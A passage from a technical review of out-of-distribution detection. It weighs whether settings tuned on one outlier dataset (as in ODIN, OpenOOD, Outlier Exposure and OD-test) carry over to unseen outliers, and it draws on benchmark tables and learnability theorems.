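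Liang and colleagues ran such an experiment in an appendix to the ODIN paper. They tuned ODIN as before on 1,000 images from one of their seven outlier datasets, then measured FPR95 on the test images of all seven, about 9,000 from each. They repeated this for every dataset, with two networks trained on CIFAR-10. These are the results for DenseNet:

| Test outliers | Softmax baseline | ODIN tuned on cropped LSUN | ODIN tuned on any of the other six |
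|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| iSUN | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 23.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Uniform noise | 12.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |

(The original table has two columns headed "LSUN (c)", for cropped. The second is evidently resized LSUN, which would otherwise be missing. The baselines for the two kinds of noise are also the other way round in the paper's main results, so one of the tables probably has these labels swapped.)

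Six of the seven tuning sets led to the same settings and so gave identical results. Based on such results, Liang and colleagues write that the choice of tuning outliers "appears to be unimportant". They suggest this is because the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images rejects most outliers in every dataset.

Cropped LSUN is the exception. Tuning on it turns the perturbation off. This roughly doubles FPR95 on resized TinyImageNet (from 7.5% to 14.9%), resized LSUN and iSUN. Tuning on any other dataset raises FPR95 on cropped LSUN from 8.1% to 13.8%. The table therefore compares only two versions of ODIN, and each is clearly worse than the other on some outliers.

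The results for Wide ResNet vary more because the tuning sets led to several perturbation sizes. The columns after the baseline show the tuning dataset. The two kinds of noise share a column because their results were identical.

| Test outliers | Softmax baseline | TinyImageNet, cropped | TinyImageNet, resized | LSUN, cropped | LSUN, resized | iSUN | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 38.9% | 23.4% | 24.5% | 27.1% | 23.4% | 24.1% | 26.5% |
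| TinyImageNet, resized | 45.6% | 25.5% | 25.5% | 32.9% | 25.8% | 25.8% | 27.9% |
| LSUN, cropped | 35.0% | 28.1% | 31.3% | 21.8% | 28.2% | 28.9% | 29.7% |
| LSUN, resized | 35.0% | 18.9% | 18.0% | 25.6% | 17.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| iSUN | 40.6% | 21.8% | 21.7% | 28.9% | 21.9% | 21.3% | 22.8% |

On test images of noise, FPR95 was at most 0.4% whatever the tuning set.

The best evidence for tuning is that the tuned ODIN detector had a lower FPR95 than the softmax baseline in all 98 combinations of network, tuning set and test set. With DenseNet and resized TinyImageNet, the wrong tuning set makes ODIN 7 points worse, but it is still 26 points better than the baseline. Tuning on random noise, which anyone can generate, worked nearly as well as tuning on photographs. The least favourable case is Wide ResNet on cropped LSUN, where tuning on resized TinyImageNet loses almost three-quarters of the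 improvement from tuning on cropped LSUN itself.

Tuning on outlier images explains only part of the improvement over the baseline. Each of the seven datasets led to a temperature of 1000 for these networks, so a designer who set a high temperature and skipped the perturbation would have matched the cropped LSUN column for DenseNet without looking at an outlier. That alone lowers FPR95 on resized TinyImageNet from 40.7% to 14.9%. But Liang and colleagues knew from trying them on outliers that high temperatures work.

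The test outliers were also easy to detect. Zhang and colleagues leave the resized versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet out of their benchmark because resizing left visible artefacts that make detection trivial. Tuning on datasets with similar artefacts might well give the same settings. This can't be the whole explanation, since tuning on noise gave the same settings for DenseNet, but the experiment includes no near outliers, which would be a harder test of the claim. It also covers only CIFAR-10, and the choice of tuning set may matter more for CIFAR-100, where noise and photographs led to very different temperatures.

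### A shared tuning set in OpenOOD v1.5

If every research group tunes on its own outliers, a new detector may beat an old one only because its designers had more suitable tuning images. Zhang and colleagues reviewed how detectors were tested in more than a hundred papers and found no consistent choice of datasets. They also found that some detectors, including ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, had been tuned on outliers from the test datasets. Such tuning makes results too optimistic, and nobody can tell how much of a reported improvement comes from the detector.

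OpenOOD v1.5 addresses this by giving all researchers the same tuning images. Models trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 are tuned on 1,000 familiar images from the usual test set and 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes. Models trained on ImageNet are tuned on 5,000 familiar images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs. The benchmark software tries each candidate setting of a post-hoc detector, keeps the one with the highest AUROC on the tuning images, and uses it for every test set.

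Zhang and colleagues reserve the 20 TinyImageNet classes for tuning to keep them out of the test. For OpenImage-O, they say only that they picked out 1,763 images, and do not describe a division by class.

The rest of TinyImageNet is one of six test sets for CIFAR-10, and the other 15,869 images of OpenImage-O are one of five for ImageNet. Even when their classes differ, images from one collection may share a photographic style, a resolution or a method of selection, so a detector's results on these two test sets may be somewhat inflated. The remaining test sets come from other collections. For CIFAR-10 they include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures, which look nothing like TinyImageNet, so good results on them show that settings can transfer to different kinds of outliers.

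ODIN does not do very well on this test. On CIFAR-10 its average AUROC is 83% on near outliers and 88% on far ones, compared with 88% and 91% for the softmax baseline, which has no settings to tune. On ImageNet it beats the baseline on far outliers, by 89% to 85%, but loses on near ones, by 75% to 76%. ODIN never lost to the baseline in its own transfer experiment, but that result does not extend to other networks and outliers, and a tuned detector can do worse than one that needs no tuning.

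Researchers still tune this way. Kim and colleagues did so in October 2026 for ReAct, ASH, VRA and several newer detectors, including SCALE, which multiplies activations by the same factor as ASH-S but doesn't remove any. All these detectors end with the energy score, so the energy score on unmodified activations is the baseline. The table gives AUROC averaged over all the test sets for two ResNets.

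| Detector | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Setting chosen for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 83.7% | 89.6% | None needed |
| ReAct | 86.9% | 89.3% | Clip above the 99th percentile |
| VRA | 87.7% | 89.4% | Remove below the 50th percentile, clip above the 99th |
| ASH-S | 89.5% | 85.2% | Remove the lowest 65% |
| SCALE | 90.2% | 86.2% | 65th percentile |

On ImageNet, all four tuned detectors beat plain energy, and the improvement extends beyond OpenImage-O. ASH-S raises AUROC from 87% to 97% on textures and from 91% to 98% on iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals. On SSB-hard, a set of near outliers, it gains only two points. Settings chosen on one kind of photograph also worked on other kinds, although the comparison can't separate the benefit of tuning from the benefit of altering the activations at all.

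On CIFAR-10, all four do worse than plain energy. The setting chosen for each is the mildest in the grid that Kim and colleagues list, the one that alters the activations least. Leaving the activations alone would apparently have scored even better on the tuning images, but the grid did not include that option. Plain energy also beats all four on the TinyImageNet test images, so the same outliers would probably have led to the right decision if the grid had included an "off" value.

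A simpler way to avoid such mistakes is to use a score without settings. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, tried five choices of settings each for ODIN and ReAct and found the results unstable. They recommend energy or the largest logit instead. That advice works for CIFAR-10, but on the ImageNet network above, AUROC would be six or seven points lower than with ASH-S or SCALE. The case for tuning on outliers is strongest when a detector with settings can outperform the simpler scores by this much.

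### Outlier Exposure and unseen kinds of outlier

ODIN's experiment and the OpenOOD tuning sets involve about a thousand outliers from a single dataset. A designer could instead collect a much broader set and hope that it resembles the unknown inputs in some general way. The main evidence for this hope comes from *Outlier Exposure*, in which Hendrycks and colleagues used outliers to train the network itself.

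Their training loss adds the ordinary classification loss for a familiar image $x$ of class $y$ to the penalty that Dhamija and colleagues use for an outlier $x'$, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$:

$$-\log S_y(x) \;+\; \lambda \left(-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \log S_c(x')\right)$$

With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, an outlier gets probabilities of 94%, 5% and 2%, and the penalty (the term in brackets) is 2.40. If the network spreads the probability evenly, the penalty falls to its minimum, $\log 3$, or 1.10. After training, outliers should have a low maximum softmax probability, so the simplest score can detect them.

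In Outlier Exposure, the outliers have no effect when the weight $\lambda$ is zero. When $\lambda$ is very high, the network learns to make uncertain predictions on outliers but learns its classes less well. A designer has to choose this hyperparameter as well as the collection of outliers, so the tuning problem remains.

Hendrycks and colleagues report that networks trained this way detect kinds of outlier that were absent from training, in both image and text experiments. They also tried Outlier Exposure on generative models, which estimate how probable an image is. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 may assign a higher probability to house numbers from SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images, and Outlier Exposure reduced this error.

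The OpenOOD benchmark is a stricter test because its training and test outliers share no classes. Zhang and colleagues trained the CIFAR models with outliers from 597 ImageNet classes. They also trained a model on 200 ImageNet classes and used the other 800 as outliers. The table shows AUROC.

| Familiar data | Softmax baseline, near | Outlier Exposure, near | Softmax baseline, far | Outlier Exposure, far |
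|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 94.8% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 88.3% | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | 83.3% | 84.8% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

The first two rows support the idea that a broad outlier set helps against unseen kinds of outliers. The far outliers for CIFAR-10 are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes, and training on photographs of mostly unrelated objects improved their detection by five points. Zhang and colleagues, however, conclude that training outliers help mainly when the test outliers resemble them. On CIFAR-100, the largest gain is on near outliers, which include TinyImageNet, and both TinyImageNet and the training outliers are drawn from ImageNet. On far outliers, several detectors that use no outlier data do better than Outlier Exposure. In the third row, training on 800 classes of outliers made far outliers slightly harder to detect.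 Zhang and colleagues did not try the method with all 1,000 ImageNet classes because they could hardly find training outliers that did not overlap with the test outliers.

Wang and colleagues studied when Outlier Exposure works. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 300,000 random images as outliers. With the softmax score, its average AUROC on six outlier datasets was 98.6%, compared with 93.4% for ordinary training. The gain was less reliable when the test outliers were new classes from the same dataset as the familiar images. AUROC rose from 92% to 96% with classes from CIFAR-10 but fell from 80% to 79% with classes from TinyImageNet.

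They then moved to larger images and harder datasets, using either photographs of places or YFCC15M, a collection of 15 million Flickr photographs, as training outliers. The advantage mostly disappeared. For a bird species classifier tested on unfamiliar species, ordinary training gave an AUROC of 88%, Outlier Exposure with places gave 79%, and Outlier Exposure with YFCC15M gave 75%. (These figures are for the easier of two sets of unfamiliar species, with the largest logit as the score.) But for an ImageNet model tested on new classes, Outlier Exposure with places raised AUROC from 80% to 82%.

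To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues used the network's activations to compute each test outlier's average distance to its nearest neighbours among the training outliers. AUROC fell as this distance grew, and a second measure of distance gave the same pattern. The 300,000 random images happened to lie close to the usual test outliers for CIFAR-10, while the larger collections did not lie close to the outliers in the harder tests. This is a correlation over a modest number of datasets, but it fits the result of another experiment, in which replacing the 300,000 images with the much larger YFCC15M did not improve detection on CIFAR-10.

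Outlier Exposure is only indirect evidence about tuning, because it trains the network on outliers. Training changes millions of weights, so a broad outlier set can teach the network a lot that choosing a temperature could not, but a poorly matched set can also do more damage. Using a broad set only to choose one or two settings is less risky, but its breadth is also likely to help less.

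## Why an outlier set cannot represent the unknown inputs of an open world

All the evidence for tuning comes from previously collected outliers. Several groups of researchers have argued that no collection can represent the outliers a deployed system will receive, because there are too many kinds to sample, tuning favours the kinds in the sample, and deployment brings different ones. If they are right, the error rate on the tuning set is a poor guide to the error rate in use.

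### The argument from unknown unknowns

Hsu and colleagues point out that when inputs have as many dimensions as an image, nobody can sample from every distribution that a classifier might meet. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images of this size.

A small sample can represent a large population if every member has the same chance of being picked, which is how a pollster can estimate the opinions of a large country from a thousand people. Outliers can't be sampled this way because there is no list of them to draw from. For the new outlier set in *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) had to pick the classes by judgement, since they knew of no way to draw at random from the concepts that might turn up. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019)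 describes the same difficulty for a designer who wants to add a "none" class to a classifier. The designer must decide whether the class should cover every possible array of pixels or only natural photographs. Almost all arrays of pixels look like noise, and a sample of natural photographs depends on who took them and where.

Any real collection therefore contains too many outliers of some kinds and none of others, and tuning adapts the detector to that selection. Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2020) argue in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* that choosing ODIN's settings with outliers overfits it to one type of outlier. Adding more images from the same source would not change this bias. Shafaei and colleagues found the bias strongest in the most flexible methods. A classifier they trained to separate two datasets was nearly perfect on those two but only 68% accurate when the outliers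 came from a third.

Designers have little control over the inputs a system receives in use. Shafaei and colleagues mention English-language phone assistants, which turn speech in another language into an unrelated English sentence. If the designers had tuned a detector for such an assistant on music and traffic noise, they would not know how well it detects Portuguese. Mondal and colleagues point out that even when a designer can get an outlier set for tuning, the real outliers are often unknown unknowns.

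Macêdo and colleagues conclude that tuning on outliers can make a detector look better than it will be in use. Simple arithmetic shows how large the error can be. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts a share $e$ of the kind of outlier used for tuning, and that kind makes up a share $w$ of the outliers that arrive later. The detector may accept none of the other outliers or all of them, so its overall rate lies between

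$$w e \quad \text{and} \quad w e + (1 - w)$$

With $e$ at 5% and $w$ at one half, the rate can be anything from 2.5% to 52.5%. If $w$ is one tenth, the range is 0.5% to 90.5%. The designer doesn't know $w$ before deployment.

This bound concerns only the estimate of the error. Tuning also leads to the wrong settings if different kinds of outlier favour different ones.

### Two settings and two kinds of outlier

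A hypothetical detector has two candidate settings and may receive two kinds of outlier, A and B. The table shows its FPR95. The threshold depends only on in-distribution inputs, so the rate for an even mixture of A and B is the average of the rates for A and B alone.

| | Kind A | Kind B | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 5% | 60% | 32.5% |
| Setting 2 | 15% | 20% | 17.5% |

A designer who has only examples of A will pick setting 1 and expect the detector to miss 5% of outliers. If A and B then arrive in equal numbers, the detector misses 32.5%, nearly twice as many as with setting 2.

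If a share $p$ of the outliers are of kind A, the rates in percent are $60 - 55p$ for setting 1 and $20 - 5p$ for setting 2. The rates are equal when $p$ is 0.8, so setting 1 is better only if more than 80% of the outliers are of kind A.

Adding examples of B would correct the choice, which is why designers collect varied outliers, but a third kind can undo the correction. Suppose setting 1 accepts 10% of kind C and setting 2 accepts 70%. With equal numbers of all three kinds, setting 1 accepts 25% of the outliers and setting 2 accepts 35%, so the designer who tuned on both A and B now has the worse setting. Comparing the settings by their highest acceptance rate on any one kind doesn't help either. Setting 2 has the lower maximum on A and B (20% against 60%), but the higher one once C is included (70% against 60%).

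### When one setting is best for every kind

The argument does not apply to the choice of settings if the same setting is best for all kinds of outlier. The designer would choose a third setting with rates of 4% on A and 12% on B whether tuning on A or B. ODIN's temperature came close to this, since the search picked 1000 for all seven outlier sets on the CIFAR-10 networks.

Suppose a detector monitors a machine's temperature, normal readings follow a Gaussian distribution, and each type of fault adds a fixed number of degrees. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score for a given fault is the ratio of the normal density to the fault density. This ratio falls as the reading rises, whether the fault adds five degrees or fifty. Flagging the hottest readings is therefore the best rule for all of these faults (a uniformly most powerful test), and tuning on one fault would be enough for the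 rest. But the same rule does worse than chance on a fault that cools the machine.

Experiments are needed to show whether image outliers behave more like a family of heating faults or a mixture of heating and cooling faults. Even when tuning finds the best setting, the estimate of that setting's error can be wrong. For example, the third setting above misses 4% of the tuning outliers but three times as many of kind B.

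The same reasoning applies to test outliers, which also come from datasets that somebody chose. Even a detector tuned without outliers may do well on every public benchmark and still fail on an unknown unknown.

### Outliers for one model and not for another

Mondal and colleagues add that what counts as an outlier depends on the trained model, so no single set can be representative for all models. The most obvious reason is that models have different classes. Photographs of parrots could serve as outliers for a classifier of British garden birds. If the owner later retrains the classifier to recognise escaped parakeets, some of those photographs become in-distribution, and tuning the detector on the old set would lead it to reject birds that the classifier can now recognise.

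Two networks trained on the same data have the same outliers, at least under the definition used here, but they may need different detector settings because they compute different activations. ODIN, for example, needed different settings for DenseNet and Wide ResNet. An outlier set can be reused for a new network trained on the same classes, but the settings chosen with it may not suit that network.

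Mondal and colleagues also point out that collecting realistic outliers can be expensive, sensitive or infeasible. The operator of a power station, for example, can't cause a range of serious faults to see what the sensors record.

### Known classes in outlier sets

Outlier sets may also contain objects from the classes the model was trained on. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the sets commonly used with ImageNet models and left out unclear cases. They counted an image as an outlier only if it showed no object from any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, even in the background.

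| Outlier set | Images containing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the contamination comes from whole classes. Places has a hayfield class, although "hay" is an ImageNet class, and its underwater pictures mostly show coral reefs or scuba divers, which are also ImageNet classes. Other cases are incidental, such as a picture of a table knife that also shows a plate, or an example of a striped texture that shows a zebra. The totals depend on the strict definition of contamination. Counting only the main object in each picture would exclude the plate but not the hayfields.

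Contamination, where test images meant to be unfamiliar contain familiar objects, makes good detectors score worse. In one picture of a flying fox, a vision transformer confidently recognised oranges in the background, and this counted as an error. A weaker ResNet missed the oranges and guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a success. Even a perfect detector would score poorly on Species, with an FPR95 of about 54%, if it accepted the contaminated images as readily as other familiar images.

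Tuning on an outlier set contaminated with known objects can select the wrong setting. Suppose half the images contain known objects. One setting accepts 90% of these and 10% of the real outliers, so it accepts 50% of the whole set. Another accepts 50% of the known objects and 30% of the real outliers, or 40% of the set. Tuning picks the second because it accepts less of the set, although it misses three times as many real outliers and rejects more known objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that contamination affects detectors unequally, though they did not test tuning. When they removed the contaminated images from four outlier sets, the Mahalanobis detector improved more than the softmax baseline on every set.

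These figures are a reason for some caution about earlier results. Sun, Guo and Li tested ReAct on Places and Textures, and SSB-hard is one of the near sets in OpenOOD. OpenOOD's tuning images for ImageNet models are less affected because they come from OpenImage-O. The problem should also be smaller for models with fewer classes, since the 1,000 ImageNet classes cover much of what people photograph.

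Removing images of known classes from an outlier set is slow. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected every image themselves to build a new set, NINCO, which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They see no way to automate this inspection for difficult outliers, because a program that could reliably filter out the known classes would itself be the kind of detector that the set is meant to test.

### Must every detector assume something about outliers?

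Supporters of tuning can reply that the alternatives also rest on assumptions about outliers. Hsu and colleagues, who set out to avoid tuning on outliers, acknowledge that without outlier examples there is no principled way to learn the probability that an input is in-distribution, so the designer has to supply prior knowledge. A tuning set at least makes the assumption visible, since anyone can look at the images.

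*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that for every detector that scores one input at a time, there is an outlier distribution $Q$, different from the in-distribution $P$, on which the detector has an AUROC of 50%, no better than chance. This holds even if the detector knows $P$ exactly, and it holds for any scoring function that meets one condition. Different inputs must share a score, and this must happen for a set of scores that $P$ produces with more than zero probability.

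A small example shows the main idea of the proof. Suppose $P$ produces four images, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, equally often, and the detector gives *a* and *b* a score of 0.9 and *c* and *d* a score of 0.4. Now suppose $Q$ produces only *a* and *c*, each half the time. Under both distributions, half the inputs score 0.9 and half score 0.4, so no threshold on the score can separate $P$ from $Q$. In general, $Q$ keeps the distribution of scores the same and moves probability between inputs that share a score. Different images can easily share a score, because a score is a single number and an image has thousands.

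Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also give a continuous example. Let $P$ be a round Gaussian cloud of points on a plane, and let the score be the log density, so that a point's score depends only on its distance from the centre. Moving every point onto a diagonal line without changing that distance produces a set of outliers. The line and the cloud look different on a plot, but they have exactly the same distribution of scores. A score based on distance from the diagonal would separate them easily but would fail on other outliers.

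The outliers in these examples are inputs that $P$ can also produce, so the theorem doesn't show that a detector of animals must fail on apples. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think it reasonable to assume that CIFAR-10 and house numbers do not overlap. If so, a detector that used the exact density of $P$ would be perfect, since every outlier would have a density of zero.

Real detectors only approximate $P$, and a small error can ruin them. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar images and 10,000 possible outliers. A generative model spreads 99% of its probability evenly over the familiar images and 1% evenly over the outliers. Each familiar image then gets a probability of 0.99 in a million, and each outlier gets one in a million. The model therefore ranks every outlier as more probable than every familiar image, even though 99% of the images it generates are familiar.

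### What a learner can and cannot guarantee

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether a learner that sees only in-distribution examples can be sure of approaching the best available detector. Let $S$ be a set of $n$ labelled training examples, $A(S)$ the rule that an algorithm learns from them, and $H$ the set of rules it can choose from. A *domain* $D$ consists of an in-distribution, an outlier distribution and the share of outliers among later inputs, and $R_D(h)$ is the average loss of rule $h$ in that domain. Detection is learnable over a collection of domains if some algorithm satisfies

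$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in H} R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n) \quad \text{for every } D \text{ in the collection}$$

where $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. One algorithm has to work for all the domains, at a rate that doesn't depend on which of them is the true one.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable if the collection contains every possible domain, except in the trivial case where all the rules in $H$ flag the same inputs. The reason is that familiar inputs and outliers can overlap. Suppose 20% of familiar inputs and 40% of outliers fall in a region where nobody can distinguish them. Accepting everything there is best if outliers make up less than a third of all inputs, and rejecting everything is best if they make up more. The training data contain no outliers, so a learner can't tell from them which choice is better.

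Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result, which holds even when familiar inputs and outliers never overlap. It covers the collection of all such domains and has three conditions. For every input, $H$ must contain a rule that flags it. There must be no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. And $H$ must have a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many ways its rules can divide up a set of inputs, as is generally true for a neural network of fixed size. Fang, Li and colleagues later proved similar results for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). Since AUROC doesn't depend on the share of outliers, not knowing that share can't be the whole problem.

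More fundamentally, any finite training set is compatible with many domains. For example, a cat classifier may have seen no hairless cats during training. A new picture of a hairless animal could then show a rare cat or a new species, and the training pictures alone are consistent with both.

Detection becomes learnable without overlap if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images of a fixed size are finite in number, but the simplest learner with such a guarantee accepts exactly the images it has seen, and for CIFAR-sized images it could need around $10^{7398}$ examples.

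A more useful condition is that every outlier lies more than some distance $\tau$ from every familiar input. A detector that accepts an input exactly when it lies within $\tau$ of a training example will then never accept an outlier, and it will reject fewer familiar inputs as the training set grows. Fang and colleagues show that detecting such far outliers is learnable under suitable conditions, and that KNN is one method that works. This approach requires no examples of outliers, but it assumes that they lie far from familiar inputs, and somebody still has to choose $\tau$.

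Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, tried a weaker demand, which lets the number of training examples depend on the domain. They also allowed the learner any rule at all. Even so, they proved that the absence of overlap is not sufficient, and they worked out which further assumptions are:

| Assumption about the domains | Learnable if the number of examples may depend on the domain | Learnable with one number for all domains |
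|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| Outliers farther than $\tau$ from familiar inputs | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs occupy a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and familiar inputs or outliers have a smooth density | Yes | Yes, under the same limit |
| No overlap, and familiar inputs have a density and fill a convex region | Yes | No |

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. "Smooth" means the density can't change faster than a known rate, which rules out outliers packed into a tiny gap between familiar inputs.

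These results count against any claim to detect outliers without assumptions, whether a method chooses its settings from in-distribution data or from a tuning set of outliers. The learners in these theorems are given no outliers, but the theorems still apply to tuned detectors. They cover every procedure that turns in-distribution examples into a detector, including one with a fixed folder of TinyImageNet images built into it. Using the folder can avoid the theorems' limits only if we assume some link between its images and the outliers that arrive later.

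The impossibility results are also worst-case results, because they require success in every domain, including ones that nobody will ever meet. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties such as those in the table. The theorems therefore leave open whether tuning works well enough in practice.

Researchers still disagree about which assumption to make. Tuning on outliers assumes that the candidate settings will rank in roughly the same order on later outliers as on the collected ones. Hsu and colleagues choose ODIN's perturbation from in-distribution data, assuming instead that a perturbation which greatly raises the scores of familiar images will raise those of outliers less. Researchers can test both assumptions on further datasets, but not on unknown unknowns. Despite their criticism, Shafaei and colleagues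 still recommend using the most varied outlier set available, together with a detector that is unlikely to overfit to it.

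## Do settings tuned on one kind of outlier work on another?

The ODIN paper concluded from its transfer experiment that the choice of tuning outliers hardly matters. Mondal and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2026, after tuning several newer detectors on different outlier sets from the OpenOOD benchmark and measuring FPR95 on each test set. For a DenseNet and a ResNet, they plotted the mean and standard deviation of FPR95 across the tuning sets. They report that the tuning set can affect FPR95 enough to change the ranking of the detectors.

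The chart comes without the underlying numbers, so it doesn't show which tuning sets worked badly. Overlapping error bars would not prove that the detectors' ranking changes, because detectors tuned on the same set might do better or worse together.

Another experiment in the same paper gives clearer evidence. Mondal and colleagues tuned five detectors in three ways: on images of Gaussian noise, on familiar images with small adversarial perturbations, and on classes left out of retrained networks. They used the same test images each time. The table shows AUROC for a ResNet trained on ImageNet, after tuning on noise and after tuning on perturbed images. Textures contains far outliers, and SSB-hard contains near ones.

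| Detector | Textures, tuned on noise | Textures, tuned on perturbed images | SSB-hard, tuned on noise | SSB-hard, tuned on perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRA | 96.0% | 86.0% | 64.4% | 72.6% |
| PLF | 95.4% | 90.2% | 64.5% | 71.9% |
| KNN | 95.3% | 97.1% | 55.0% | 62.6% |
| ASH | 95.0% | 96.7% | 73.6% | 73.0% |
| ReAct | 92.7% | 89.7% | 73.2% | 72.5% |

On Textures, VRA is the best of the five detectors after tuning on noise and the worst after tuning on perturbed images. A designer comparing the detectors on this test set would choose VRA in the first case and KNN in the second. These results come from a single network, so differences of a point or two mean little, but VRA's result changes by ten points between the two cases.

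### A test with three datasets

Shafaei and colleagues proposed a test for this problem, called OD-test, in 2018, when many researchers still tuned and tested a detector on outliers from the same dataset. The experimenter trains a classifier on a source dataset, such as CIFAR-10, and chooses the detector's settings to separate source images from the outliers in a second dataset, such as handwritten digits. The experimenter then measures the detector's accuracy on new source images and outliers from a third dataset, such as pictures of clothing. Shafaei and colleagues repeated this for every compatible combination of datasets and averaged the results. They weighted source images and outliers equally, so guessing would score 50%.

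In OD-test, the tuning outliers determine the threshold as well as the other settings, so the threshold can also fail on other outliers. Suppose familiar images score between 0.7 and 1, and the tuning outliers are noise images that score between 0.2 and 0.3. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 separates the two groups, and a designer might choose 0.5. If the outliers in the third dataset score about 0.6, the detector accepts all of them. A threshold of 0.7 would have rejected them without rejecting any familiar images. FPR95 avoids this problem because its threshold depends only on in-distribution inputs.

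Shafaei and colleagues used six source datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to photographs of 96 by 96 pixels, and up to eight outlier sets for each. This gave 46 pairs of a source and an outlier set for the usual test, and 308 triplets for OD-test. The usual test overestimated accuracy most for flexible methods, such as the classifier whose accuracy fell to 68% on a third dataset. Unlike a method that only sets a threshold on the softmax score, a network with millions of weights can learn almost any difference between two collections, including their typical colours or image quality.

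ODIN was the most accurate method on the larger images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because the networks are old and even the larger images are small by current standards. The principle of tuning on one kind of outlier and testing on others is still in use. OpenOOD follows it, but with one fixed tuning set for each group of models, whereas OD-test averages over many. A detector that happens to suit OpenOOD's tuning set therefore has an advantage that it would lose in OD-test.

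An average over 308 triplets doesn't show when settings transfer, so we need to compare particular kinds of outlier.

### Near and far outliers can need different settings

ODIN's designers tested their networks trained on 80 CIFAR-100 classes on eight outlier sets, including the 20 remaining classes (CIFAR-20). These are the best settings for DenseNet on each set, with the resulting FPR95:

| Outliers | Best temperature | Best perturbation | Softmax baseline, FPR95 | ODIN, FPR95 |
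|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20 | 1 | 0.0002 | 84.1% | 81.1% |
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 1000 | 0.0020 | 72.9% | 22.7% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 1000 | 0.0022 | 84.4% | 46.3% |
| LSUN, cropped | 1000 | 0.0036 | 67.1% | 20.9% |
| LSUN, resized | 1000 | 0.0020 | 84.9% | 45.9% |
| iSUN | 1000 | 0.0020 | 86.1% | 50.2% |
| Uniform noise | 1 | 0.0028 | 100.0% | 0.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 1 | 0.0026 | 98.5% | 1.2% |

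The best temperature for CIFAR-20 is the lowest in the grid, while the best for every other set of photographs is the highest, 1000. The same pattern held for two other networks. Tuning on CIFAR-20 leaves ODIN with almost no effect, so anyone who did this would probably lose most of the large improvement on TinyImageNet and LSUN. It is unknown how much tuning on the other photographs would harm detection of CIFAR-20, because ODIN's designers did not publish results for CIFAR-20 at a temperature of 1000.

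A high temperature helps only if the average gap between the largest logit and the others is larger for familiar images than for outliers. The designers give the example of an apple, one of the 80 known classes, and a red pepper, which is not. The network's outputs for the two pictures are very similar, and both have second and third largest outputs close to the largest. The average gap therefore can't separate them well.

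The two kinds of noise look nothing like the training images, yet their best temperature is also 1, with a perturbation more than ten times as large as for CIFAR-20. The settings therefore don't change steadily from near outliers to far ones.

A statistical measure of distance doesn't predict which settings a set of outliers needs. The detector's designers computed the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two sets of images have the same distribution, between the 80 known classes and each set of photographs. It was 0.06 for CIFAR-20, about 0.10 for resized TinyImageNet and 0.40 for cropped TinyImageNet. The two versions of TinyImageNet need almost the same settings, although their distances from the known classes are very different. Resized TinyImageNet's distance is much closer to CIFAR-20's, but it needs a temperature 1,000 times as high as CIFAR-20 does.

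The ImageNet results of Mondal and colleagues also show a conflict between near and far outliers for some detectors. Tuning VRA on perturbed images instead of noise lowers its AUROC by 10 points on Textures (far) and raises it by 8 on SSB-hard (near). The same change lowers PLF's AUROC by 5 points on Textures and raises it by 7 on SSB-hard. KNN improves on both test sets.

### Thresholds in dialogue systems

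The same question comes up outside image recognition. A bank's chatbot sorts each message into one of a fixed list of intents, such as reporting a lost card, and should notice when a message fits none of them. Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques*, tested four scores for detecting such messages on seven datasets. They chose each threshold to maximise the sum of the accuracy on familiar messages and the share of outliers flagged, using validation messages that included some outliers.

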